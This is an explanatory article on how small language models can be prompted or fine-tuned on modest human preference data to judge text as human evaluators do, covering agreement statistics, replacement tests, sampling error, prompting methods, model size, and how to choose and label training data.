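# Training small language models to match human evaluators with modest, well-chosen preference data

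## What it means for a small model to match human evaluators

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its output depends on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and its size usually means how many parameters it has. Small language models have up to about 8 billion parameters and run on a single graphics card. The largest have hundreds of billions or more, and most users pay a company for each request they send to them.

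Models of every size now do the work of human evaluators, such as deciding which of two chatbot answers is better, whether an advertisement breaks the rules, or how many points out of five a summary deserves. People do this work slowly and must be paid for it. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) paid their raters $20 for judging 20 questions. A small model that reached the same verdicts would cost very little per item.

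Developers first pretrain a model by running an enormous body of text through it and adjusting its parameters until it predicts the next word well. The model learns grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, but little about what a reader wants. Zheng and colleagues give an example from LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model with 13 billion parameters, which correctly answered a multiple-choice question about central banks buying bonds. When the user then asked for three examples of the effect on daily life, the model gave three variations on "increasing the money supply".

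Prompting changes the model's input but not its parameters. The user puts instructions, scoring criteria or a few worked examples before the text to be evaluated. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a much smaller set of examples of the task. These can be good answers for the model to imitate, or preference pairs, which each contain two answers to the same request and a label for the one people preferred.

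A small model can serve as a judge or a writer. A judge scores texts or picks the better of two, and it matches human evaluators when its judgments agree with theirs. A writer produces answers, and the evaluators decide whether they like them. People seldom have time to rate everything a writer produces, so researchers often use a judge model instead, and its errors affect the writer's score.

### Three claims

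Researchers hope that a modest number of human judgments, from a few hundred to about ten thousand, can make up for the lack of a bigger model or a better prompt. This involves three claims, and each needs its own comparison.

One claim is that data can replace parameters. Testing it means comparing a small model trained on human judgments with a much larger model without that training, on the same items. A second claim is that data can replace prompt work. Here the trained model is compared with the same small model given the best prompt anyone can write for it, instead of the training. A third claim is that the quality of data can replace its quantity, so that a small set of well-chosen and carefully checked judgments trains a model as well as a far larger unchecked set. Testing this means training the same model separately on each set.

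The answers can differ. A trained 8-billion-parameter judge might easily beat the same model using its best prompt without training, yet still trail a large model with a mediocre prompt. That result would support the claim about prompts but count against the claim about parameters.

An early experiment on models that write answers shows how much the result depends on what one measures. MT-Bench, introduced by Zheng and colleagues, consists of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored the answers out of ten. The pretrained LLaMA with 7 billion parameters got 2.74 and the version with 13 billion got 2.61, so nearly doubling the size did not improve the score. Fine-tuning the smaller model on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its score to 5.95, while fine-tuning it on the full collection of about 257,000 conversation segments raised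 it only to 6.00.

The advantage of a small, good dataset over a larger model or more data did not extend to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 3,000 conversations raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.3, while the full collection raised it to 47.1, level with the larger pretrained model. The small set had taught the model a manner of answering and little else. The experiment also trained the model to imitate conversations, without human preference labels, and used GPT-4 as the evaluator.

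The same study also tested Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA, as a judge. With each of three prompts, it gave the same verdict in only 11% to 16% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped. After training on 20,000 human votes, it did so in 65%. That favours training over prompting, though three prompts are a limited test of prompting, and both the model and the dataset were larger than the small models and modest datasets considered here.

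### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. When the items are preference pairs and one rater is a judge, it is usually called pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the answer people preferred. Guessing gives 50%, or about 33% if ties are allowed.

Both figures depend heavily on the choice of items. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened, so a test set full of lopsided pairs will inflate any judge's score. The order of the answers can distort scores even more. RewardBench, a widely used test for judges, puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the order before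 running their own comparison.

Then there are rare labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 advertisements are harmful. A judge that calls every one of them benign agrees with the human labels 95% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa deals with this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each in their own usual proportions. For the judge that never finds anything, p_e = 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. A second judge that finds 30 of the 50 harmful ads and raises 20 false alarms is right about 960 ads, or 96%, only one percentage point better. But its p_e = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so its kappa is 0.055 / 0.095, or about 0.58.

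Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it changes with the rarity of a label even when the judge's skill stays the same. Suppose the second judge is given a new batch with only 10 harmful ads in 1,000, and it still catches 60% of the harmful ads and wrongly flags 2.1% of the benign ones. Its accuracy rises, but its kappa falls by almost half.

| Judge | Harmful ads per 1,000 | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
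|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything benign | 50 | 95.0% | 0 | 50% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2.1% | 50 | 96.0% | 0.58 | 79% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 2.1% | 10 | 97.5% | 0.32 | 79% |

The last column averages the share of harmful ads caught and the share of benign ads passed. This average does not depend on how rare harmful ads are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for choosing judges, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. That argument is reasonable for harmful ads defined by a firm policy, but less convincing for preferences, where there is no true label apart from what the raters said.

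Real data can also combine high raw agreement with a low kappa. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators put a two-way label on benchmark questions. For the Danish set, all three agreed on 84% of items and pairs of annotators agreed on 89% on average. Yet Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, because nearly every item had the same label and nearly all of the agreement would be expected by chance. This problem is common in safety work, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures. If the two diverge, the first thing to check is how common each label is.

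Second, the handling of ties probably widens the gap between exact agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench and found exact agreement with people of 79% to 85%, but a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51. Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge, had 81% and 0.41. The researchers attribute the gap to chance, but they drop pairs that people called a tie when they compute exact agreement, and seem to keep them when they compute kappa. With two evenly balanced labels and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. So chance accounts for about 15 points of a gap that averages 39, and ties are the most likely explanation for much of the rest.

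For scores on a scale, or for more than two raters, the common choice is Krippendorff's alpha. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between raters, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. With squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16, whereas plain kappa treats both the same. Alpha also handles missing ratings, which is one reason *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers it to correlation for judges that score from 1 to 5. Rare labels distort alpha much as they distort kappa. Alpha also describes the whole group of raters at once, so a low value for three people and a model doesn't show which of the four disagrees with the rest.

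Rank correlation measures whether two raters put items in the same order. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the raters order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so it runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that raters can correlate perfectly and still be systematically offset. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point above the human score has a rank correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of 0. This offset is harmless when picking the better of two answers, but under a rule such as "publish anything that scores 4 or more", it would let through answers that humans scored 3.

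Correlation can also be low when agreement is high. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) describe a set of machine-written summaries to which experts gave the top score of 5 for factual consistency 89% of the time. A rater who nearly always gives a 5 will agree with the experts on most items, but the scores have almost no variation to correlate. In a small example of this kind, Calderon et al. computed a Spearman correlation of −0.04.

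### Human agreement is a benchmark, not a ceiling

A pairwise accuracy of 75% means little without knowing how often people agree with each other. James, citing work from 2022, advises against treating that rate of agreement as a hard ceiling on a model's accuracy. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), which compared classifiers with annotators across 13 languages, reflects an older view. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between annotators "approximates an upper bound" for a classifier.

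Suppose each annotator independently gives the majority preference 85% of the time. Two annotators agree when both give the majority preference or neither does, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. A judge that always gives the majority preference agrees with each annotator 85% of the time. This is more than ten points higher because the judge's verdicts contain no individual noise, while both annotators' choices do. The judge's agreement rate is higher for any p between one half and one, where p is the rate at which annotators give the majority preference, since p² + (1 − p)² is then smaller than p.

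The MT-Bench study has the real numbers. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six chatbots of early 2023 and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, with the answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted the researchers recorded a tie. They then computed agreement in two ways, once with all votes and once with only those pairs on which both parties had a clear preference. These are the results for the first question of each conversation:

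| Who agrees with whom | Ties included | Clear preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Claude-v1 and a person | 54% | 85% |
| The human majority and a person | 81% | 90% |

GPT-4's well-known 85% agreement with people, higher than the 81% between people, excludes ties. Removing ties cut the GPT-4 comparison from 1,343 votes to 859, and presumably took out the close pairs. This can hide large differences between models. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, matched GPT-4 on clear preferences but was twelve points behind with ties included, because it so often reversed its judgment when the answers changed places. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people slightly less often than they agreed with each other (66% against 67%).

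The bottom row is the better estimate of a ceiling, and Zheng and colleagues describe it as one. It is slightly high because each person's own vote counts toward the majority. If two people agree 81% of the time, the formula above implies that each sides with the majority about 89% of the time, close to the measured 90%. GPT-4 in 2023 was therefore above the benchmark on clear preferences but about five points below the ceiling.

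Models have improved enormously since then, but the figure has changed little. In the 2026 comparison by Norman and colleagues, which treats ties somewhat differently, the best judge on MT-Bench was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 85%. Qwen 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model given only a prompt, scored 81%. With a ceiling of around 90%, larger models have little room to do better. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, Sonnet scored 92% and Qwen 65%. A small judge can therefore come close to matching people's taste in ordinary chatbot answers while remaining far from matching an expert who checks the mathematics.

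Some human disagreement is plain error. When a rater in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. People also contradict themselves. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verdicts change when the order of the answers is swapped. On its harder material, human verdicts changed for about a third of pairs. This test does not measure correctness, so a judge can pass it and still disagree with people. Other disagreement is a real difference of opinion, and in those cases a judge that always sides with the majority gets an excellent score while ignoring everyone else.

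### The alternative annotator test

None of these measures shows whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues built a statistical test for that decision. It checks whether the model represents a group of raters at least as well as a member of that group does.

1. Find at least three human raters and have them label 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. Have the model label the same items.
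2. Set one rater aside. For each item, work out what share of the remaining raters chose the model's label, and what share chose the label of the person set aside.
3. Credit the item to the model if its share is at least as high as the person's, and to the person if theirs is at least as high as the model's. If they are level, both get the credit. The average over all items gives each side an "advantage probability".
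4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's probability is higher than the person's probability minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is: 0.2 where the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers, 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Do the same for every rater in turn, with a correction for running several tests at once. If the model wins against at least half of the raters, it passes.

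Suppose three people vote A, A and B on a pair, and the model votes A. Setting aside the B voter leaves two A votes. The model matches both and the B voter matches neither, so only the model gets credit. Setting aside one of the A voters leaves one A vote and one B vote. The model and that A voter each match one of them, so both get credit. A judge that always gave the majority vote would get credit on every item against every rater, and the paper proves that no judge can do better on this test.

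A model can fail the test even when its agreement rate is higher than that between human raters. On a subset of MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 68% of items, while pairs of human raters agreed on 66%. GPT-4o still failed, as did the other five models in the study. A person agrees with the majority more often than with another person, so these two rates aren't directly comparable, and the test compares model and person on equal terms. Success depended mostly on the task. Of the two small models, working from instructions alone, Llama 3.1 passed on three of the eight text datasets and Mistral 7B on one. All of these passes were on the sentiment of restaurant reviews or the framing of news articles.

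A model can easily pass the test when the human raters are careless, so a pass means little unless the researcher also reports how well the raters agreed with each other. Skewed labels also make the test too easy. On the summaries where experts gave a 5 for consistency 89% of the time, a program that always printed "5" would pass. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a correction that gives more weight to items with rare labels.

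A more practical obstacle is that every rater has to label the same items, whereas preference data usually comes from large pools of people who each contribute a few votes. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this several hundred times on resampled items. The model passes if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the swap raises disagreement by more than a tenth. One of the paper's 20 datasets, a set of images, has known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

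As of late 2026, across 18 models prompted as judges, 35% of the pairings of model and dataset passed with a standard prompt, and 47% passed when each model could use its best one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large Google model, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Among small models, Qwen3-8B passed on 4 of 12, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on 2 of 12 each, and Gemma 3 4B on 2 of 17. On MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, the raters' own alpha was 0.28. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while swapping in Qwen3-8B lowered it to 0.19, a larger drop than the test allows. None of these small models had been trained for the task, so this is the gap that modest preference data would have to close.

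Omar and colleagues recommend running the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below about 0.1 even a model that answers at random starts to pass. They also note that no test of this kind can detect a mistake that the model shares with the raters. The whole pool of raters may also be too coarse a standard. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool, but only one of them passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

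### Sampling error

An agreement rate measured on a limited test set is an estimate. For a rate p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If a judge agrees with people on 75% of 500 pairs, the margin is 3.8 points, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 79%. Halving that margin to 1.9 points takes four times as many pairs, or 2,000. With only 100 pairs, the margin is 8.5 points.

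This puts a number of published comparisons in doubt, including the best-known one. GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench was measured on 859 votes, and the 81% agreement between people on 479. The four-point difference would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points if every vote were independent, and the true margin is wider because the same raters and questions recur. GPT-4 may well have agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, but that experiment did not establish it. Rankings of judges are even less certain. In the 2026 comparison on MT-Bench, judges next to each other in the ranking differed by an average of 0.6 points of kappa, which is far too small a difference for a test of 2,391 pairs to detect.

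A test of about 100 items can still be enough for a yes-or-no decision about replacing a rater, because the allowance in such a test is generous. Comparing a trained small judge with a prompted large one takes more items. The efficient method is to run both on the same pairs and look only at those where one is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 20% of pairs, a three-point lead on 500 pairs has a margin of error of 3.9 points and could be luck. It would take about 850 pairs for the margin of error to fall below three points.

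## What prompting achieves without training

Prompting is the cheapest way to make a small judge model agree more with people, because it leaves the parameters unchanged and needs few or no human labels. The simplest prompt asks which of two answers is better. A rubric adds written criteria, which someone has to draft and the model has to process again with every item. Worked examples show the model past human judgments, which someone must first collect. Asking for reasoning before the verdict makes each judgment slower and more expensive, because the model writes a paragraph instead of a single letter. In automatic prompt search, a program tests many wordings on items that people have labelled. A user can also run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict, but five votes cost five times as much as one.

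### Rubrics and worked examples

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared several of these options on large models from 2025 and 2026. The models picked the better of two AI safety research proposals, and a pick was correct if it matched an experienced researcher's preference. They were tested with four prompts: a bare question, the human raters' rubric, a set of researchers' past judgments, and both the rubric and the judgments.

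Most models did worst with the bare question. Adding past judgments to the rubric as examples helped some models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Anthropic's Opus 5. The models' written justifications may explain why. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like, and such rules don't carry over well to new proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore used the rubric alone for their main results. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two prompts could easily be luck.

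The rubric given to both raters and models included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had inspired it. This instruction had little effect on the models. When both proposals answered the same question, that question still seemed to drive 42% of their predictions. Deleting the question from the prompt raised accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three verdicts per model. Still, it suggests that removing a distraction may work better than telling a model to ignore it.

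Even with a detailed rubric, small models can score answers very differently from people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, on 300 answers that nine people had also scored from 0 to 100. The rubric listed five criteria and described each band of about 20 points. Llama's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.275 with the average human score and Qwen's had 0.340, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship. On average, Llama scored answers 23 points higher than the people did, and Qwen 10 points higher.

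Both judges were still very consistent when they scored each answer three times. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers and Qwen for 92.3%, although Llama's scores were further from the human evaluators' scores. Agreement with the human evaluators depended heavily on the subject. The correlations were 0.59 and 0.68 on factual questions, but neither judge got above 0.16 on reasoning or writing.

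All 300 answers came from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a tiny model by current standards, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. The judges might do better on the fluent answers of a modern chatbot. Human raters could easily tell the answers apart, so the low correlations don't seem to be the result of answers that were all equally bad. The scores of any two raters correlated at 0.967 on average, which is remarkably high for open-ended text. Perhaps most answers were obviously right or obviously wrong, which would make the judges' failure worse than it looks, or perhaps the ratings were less independent than Tiwari intended. The study also used only one prompt, so we can't tell how much the rubric helped.

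### Reasoning before the verdict

A model that writes out its reasons first has a chance to notice a mistake before it commits itself. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested whether this brings judges closer to people. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and a second person reviewed the choices. Twelve judges then did the same task, three of them small. These are some of the results when one request asked for all five verdicts and no reasons:

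| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Readable verdicts | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 49.4 | 100% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.4% | 46.5 | 95.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 25.8 | 73.2% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 24.2 | 74.3% | 43.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 21.5 | 62.7% | 41.9% |
| Always says "tie" | 47.7% | 21.3 | – | – |

Macro-F1 scores a judge separately on each label (A, B and tie), penalising both missed and mistaken uses, and averages the three scores. A judge therefore can't do well by always giving the most common label. Ties made up 95% of the human labels for safety, but the judges chose tie far too rarely. The small judges also often failed to give a verdict the scoring program could read, and each failure counted as an error.

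Asking the judges for reasons raised macro-F1 by 1.4 points on average. All of that gain came from the three small judges, which improved by 7.0 points, while six of the other nine got worse. The small judges' share of readable verdicts also rose by 10.9 points, so asking for reasons may have helped mainly by getting them to follow the required answer format.

More elaborate prompting lowered macro-F1. When the judges assessed each of the five criteria in a separate request, asking for reasons lowered the score by 1.5 points. Five requests with reasons, the most expensive arrangement in the study, scored 3.0 points below a single request with reasons. In 2025, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* had similarly found that step-by-step reasoning added little once the prompt contained clear criteria.

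Some very capable models may benefit more from reasoning. On the research proposals, the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 48% at its low reasoning setting to 60% at its highest. It was the only model that improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

A judge's reasons are a poor way to check its verdicts, even when they sound convincing. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the reasons a judge gave for wrong verdicts, without showing the answers being judged. Most of these reasons were coherent arguments for the wrong verdict. Readers could work out the judge's verdict from 87% of them, and only 2% pointed to the human annotators' verdict.

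### The choice of wording

The same researchers also gave all twelve judges three prompts that differed in wording and output format, then ranked the judges for each of the 35 combinations of language and criterion. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only four combinations. Some of this variation is expected when scores are close. On naturalness, for instance, the top four judges were within about two points of each other on average, so a few changed verdicts could change which judge came first. Overall results were steadier. In each language, the prompt that the researchers selected by vote scored within 1.1 points of the prompt with the best average, and the same judge came first under both.

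However, the selected prompt was the best of the three on all five criteria for only 12 of the 84 combinations of judge and language. This supports tuning the prompt to each judge, which a program can do automatically. The program generates variations, often by asking a language model to rewrite the prompt based on the mistakes it led to, then scores each one on labelled items and keeps the best. Testing 50 prompts on 200 pairs each takes 10,000 judgments, which is feasible for a small model on its own graphics card.

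In the replacement tests by Omar and colleagues, letting each model use its best prompt raised the pass rate by 12 points. But choosing the best prompt with hindsight overstates its accuracy. Suppose that 20 prompts would each be right on 75% of pairs in the long run. On 100 labelled pairs, each prompt's score would have a standard error of 4.3 points, and if the prompts erred independently, the highest of the 20 scores would be about 83%. Real prompts for the same judge share most of their mistakes, so the overstatement is smaller, but measuring it requires a fresh set of labels.

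Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their prompts on the same pairs they used for evaluation. A proper test needs one labelled set for choosing the prompt and another for evaluating it. Several hundred labels are also enough to consider training the judge, so a careful prompt search loses part of the saving in labelling that makes prompting attractive.

### Repeated votes

Majority voting works when the voters make different mistakes. If a judge is right 75% of the time and its five votes are independent, the majority will be right 90% of the time. Repeated runs of one model are far from independent. In Tiwari's study, each of the two judges kept giving the same scores.

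Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how much of the benefit this destroys. They estimated ρ, the correlation between the errors of repeated votes on the same item. It is 0 if the votes err independently and 1 if they are always all right or all wrong together. In their model, each item has its own probability q that a single vote on it will be right, and q varies from item to item:

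q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's accuracy with a single vote. When ρ is close to 1, s is close to 0, and on nearly every item the judge is either almost always right or almost always wrong. More votes can't correct the items it almost always gets wrong. For the judge that is right 75% of the time, the formula gives an accuracy with five votes of 75.6% if ρ is 0.7 and 75.0% if ρ is 0.95.

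The measured correlations were in this range. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models, even though the researchers had made the output more random so that the votes could differ. The smallest model scored 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. The formula predicted the accuracy of each panel of this kind to within two points.

Combining different models doesn't help much, because they also make many of the same mistakes. In PRIMEAPE, when one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with 38% across all comparisons. The five judges' majority vote had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and adding the weaker judges lowered it further.

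Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B scored 61.7% alone and 89.7% after debating the much stronger GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so the small model may simply have adopted its answers. The researchers didn't keep the raw responses, and they caution against attributing the change to the debate.

### Whether a larger model solves the problem

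If rewriting the prompt does so little, the obvious alternative is a larger model. In the same study, Yang and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models from 2025, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using the same main prompt on four datasets. LLMBar tests whether a judge can identify which answer follows the instructions, PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain human preferences on a wide range of requests, and Judge's Verdict contains technical answers graded on three levels.

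| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

On two of the four datasets, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1.7-billion one, though it is almost twenty times as large. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters clearly helped, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No later step was statistically significant after correcting for 18 tests. However, the tests compared only neighbouring sizes. On LLMBar, the 32-billion model beat the 4-billion one, two steps below it, by six points, which may well be a real improvement.

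Stronger judges were also less sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping the two answers changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, but only 12% to 15% of the verdicts from MiniMax's large models.

The gap between sizes is much larger in PRIMEAPE, where Llama 3.1 had a macro-F1 of 40.7 with 70 billion parameters and 24.2 with 8 billion. This is probably partly because Mikhailov and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as errors, while Yang and colleagues left them out of their accuracy figures. The range of languages may also have hurt the small models. Age matters as well as size. Qwen3-32B, at 46.5, did clearly better than the older Qwen2.5-72B, at 38.6. A user with a small judge from 2024 might therefore gain more by switching to a newer one of the same size than by rewriting the prompt.

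Even the largest models can be poor at predicting what experts prefer. On TASTE, the best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of pairs, and almost all the models were within the range expected from guessing. Human experts would match an estimated 77%. To estimate this, the team drew scores for the two proposals behind each label from researchers who had not discussed them with the labeler, then checked whether those scores favored the same proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

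These were the easier cases for people, because the team kept only pairs on which the researcher felt strongly confident after a discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. That implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, far worse than guessing. This fits the models' tendency to favor the proposal that best answers the question.

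A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, since the researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance on the proposals, though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten points either way, so the benchmark can't rank the models reliably.

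Large models can show good research judgment on some tasks. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks and scored them by the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' score with less than half the computing power. The tasks and models differ from those in TASTE, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can be good at finding out what works and still be poor at predicting which proposal a researcher will like. Predicting preferences takes information about the people who hold them, which adding parameters doesn't provide.

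### Prompting small models to write

A prompt can also substitute for training when a small model writes the answers. The best-known attempt is URIAL, which Lin and colleagues introduced in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). URIAL puts a general instruction and three fixed examples of good answers before every request to a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. With OpenAI's models as evaluators, Mistral 7B prompted this way matched the version its developer had fine-tuned.

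Lin and colleagues had a plausible explanation. They compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions one word at a time and found that the two usually predicted the same next word. The differences were mostly in style, such as opening phrases and disclaimers. If fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, three examples might be enough to convey it.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later found, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), that URIAL trailed fine-tuned models on MT-Bench, especially when the pretrained model was strong. Adding carefully chosen examples to the prompt narrowed the gap. When only a few examples were available for either method, prompting was a reasonable alternative to fine-tuning. However, MT-Bench scores come from a judge model, so these results don't establish how people would have rated the answers.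 Prompting also requires extra computation for every request, because the model has to process the examples each time, whereas fine-tuning uses them only during training.

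## Choosing and labelling a small set of human judgments

A model needs examples of a particular group's judgments to predict what that group will prefer. A careless label or a redundant item does far more damage in a set of 500 examples than in a set of 500,000. A sensible order is to set aside a test set, write down the standard, choose the raters, check that they agree, select the training items, and then decide how to handle disagreements.

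### The test set

Developers should set aside a random sample of items for testing before choosing any for training. If they first pick the most instructive items for training and test on the rest, the test set no longer resembles the texts the judge will evaluate in use. Answers to the same request should all go into the same set, either training or testing. Otherwise, the judge can score higher on the test because it was trained on the same request.

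For a judge that is right 75% of the time, cutting the test from 500 pairs to 200 widens the margin of error from about 4 points to 6. A team that can collect 1,000 labels might reasonably use half of them for testing. A smaller test leaves more labels for training, but the team may be unable to tell whether the training helped.

A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare label. If fewer than 1% of items are harmful, a random sample of 500 will usually contain fewer than five of them. One remedy is to sample heavily from the items that a rough model flags and lightly from the rest, then weight the results to correct for each item's chance of selection.

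The same labels can also be used to check a model that will do the labelling itself. Dropbox's *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance* describes how the company compares a language model's ratings of search results with a small set of careful human ratings before using the model to rate results in bulk.

### The written standard

Raters can follow their own taste or apply written criteria. Their own taste is the better guide if the aim is to please users like them. Written criteria make labels more consistent and help raters settle disagreements, but a judge model trained on those labels learns the criteria, including any mistakes in them. For advertising policy, raters have to apply written criteria because the policy is the standard.

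In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much labels improve when annotators receive guidance. They were building reward models, which are trained to score answers, giving higher scores to answers that people are expected to prefer. The same annotators labelled three batches of preference pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers used each batch to improve a reward model whose average benchmark score was 71.0.

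Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points. Labels raised it by 1.1 points when annotators also saw notes written by language models. These notes described the type of task, the qualities a user would want and how to choose between the two answers. Labels made under the full protocol raised the score by 3.2 points. Under this protocol, annotators had to check factual claims with a search engine and run the code in programming answers, and they could consult other language models as long as they made the final decision.

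The three batches were not perfectly matched. When the researchers trained judges on each batch beforehand, the scores differed by up to 0.6 points, so differences between the batches could explain the entire 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling. The 3.2-point gain is much too large to explain that way. However, many of the benchmark questions have a correct answer, and checking facts probably helps less when people are choosing between two poems.

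The guidance also changed what the labels meant, because annotators applied a guideline that a language model had written for each pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may miss minority preferences. A team that wants to learn its users' tastes could use the fact-checking tools without the advice on which qualities to value.

### The raters and their agreement

A short course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) compares the usual sources of labels. Crowd workers are fast and cheap, but their quality and training vary. Domain experts produce better labels but are expensive and scarce. Academic projects often use researchers or graduate students, and language models are now a fourth option.

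A small set makes experts more affordable. Liu and colleagues estimated that their annotations cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 1,000 pairs from similar annotators would cost at most $700. A specialist who charged $100 an hour and took five minutes per pair would cost about $8,300 for the same number. That is expensive for a hobby project, but not for a company that would otherwise buy 100,000 crowd labels.

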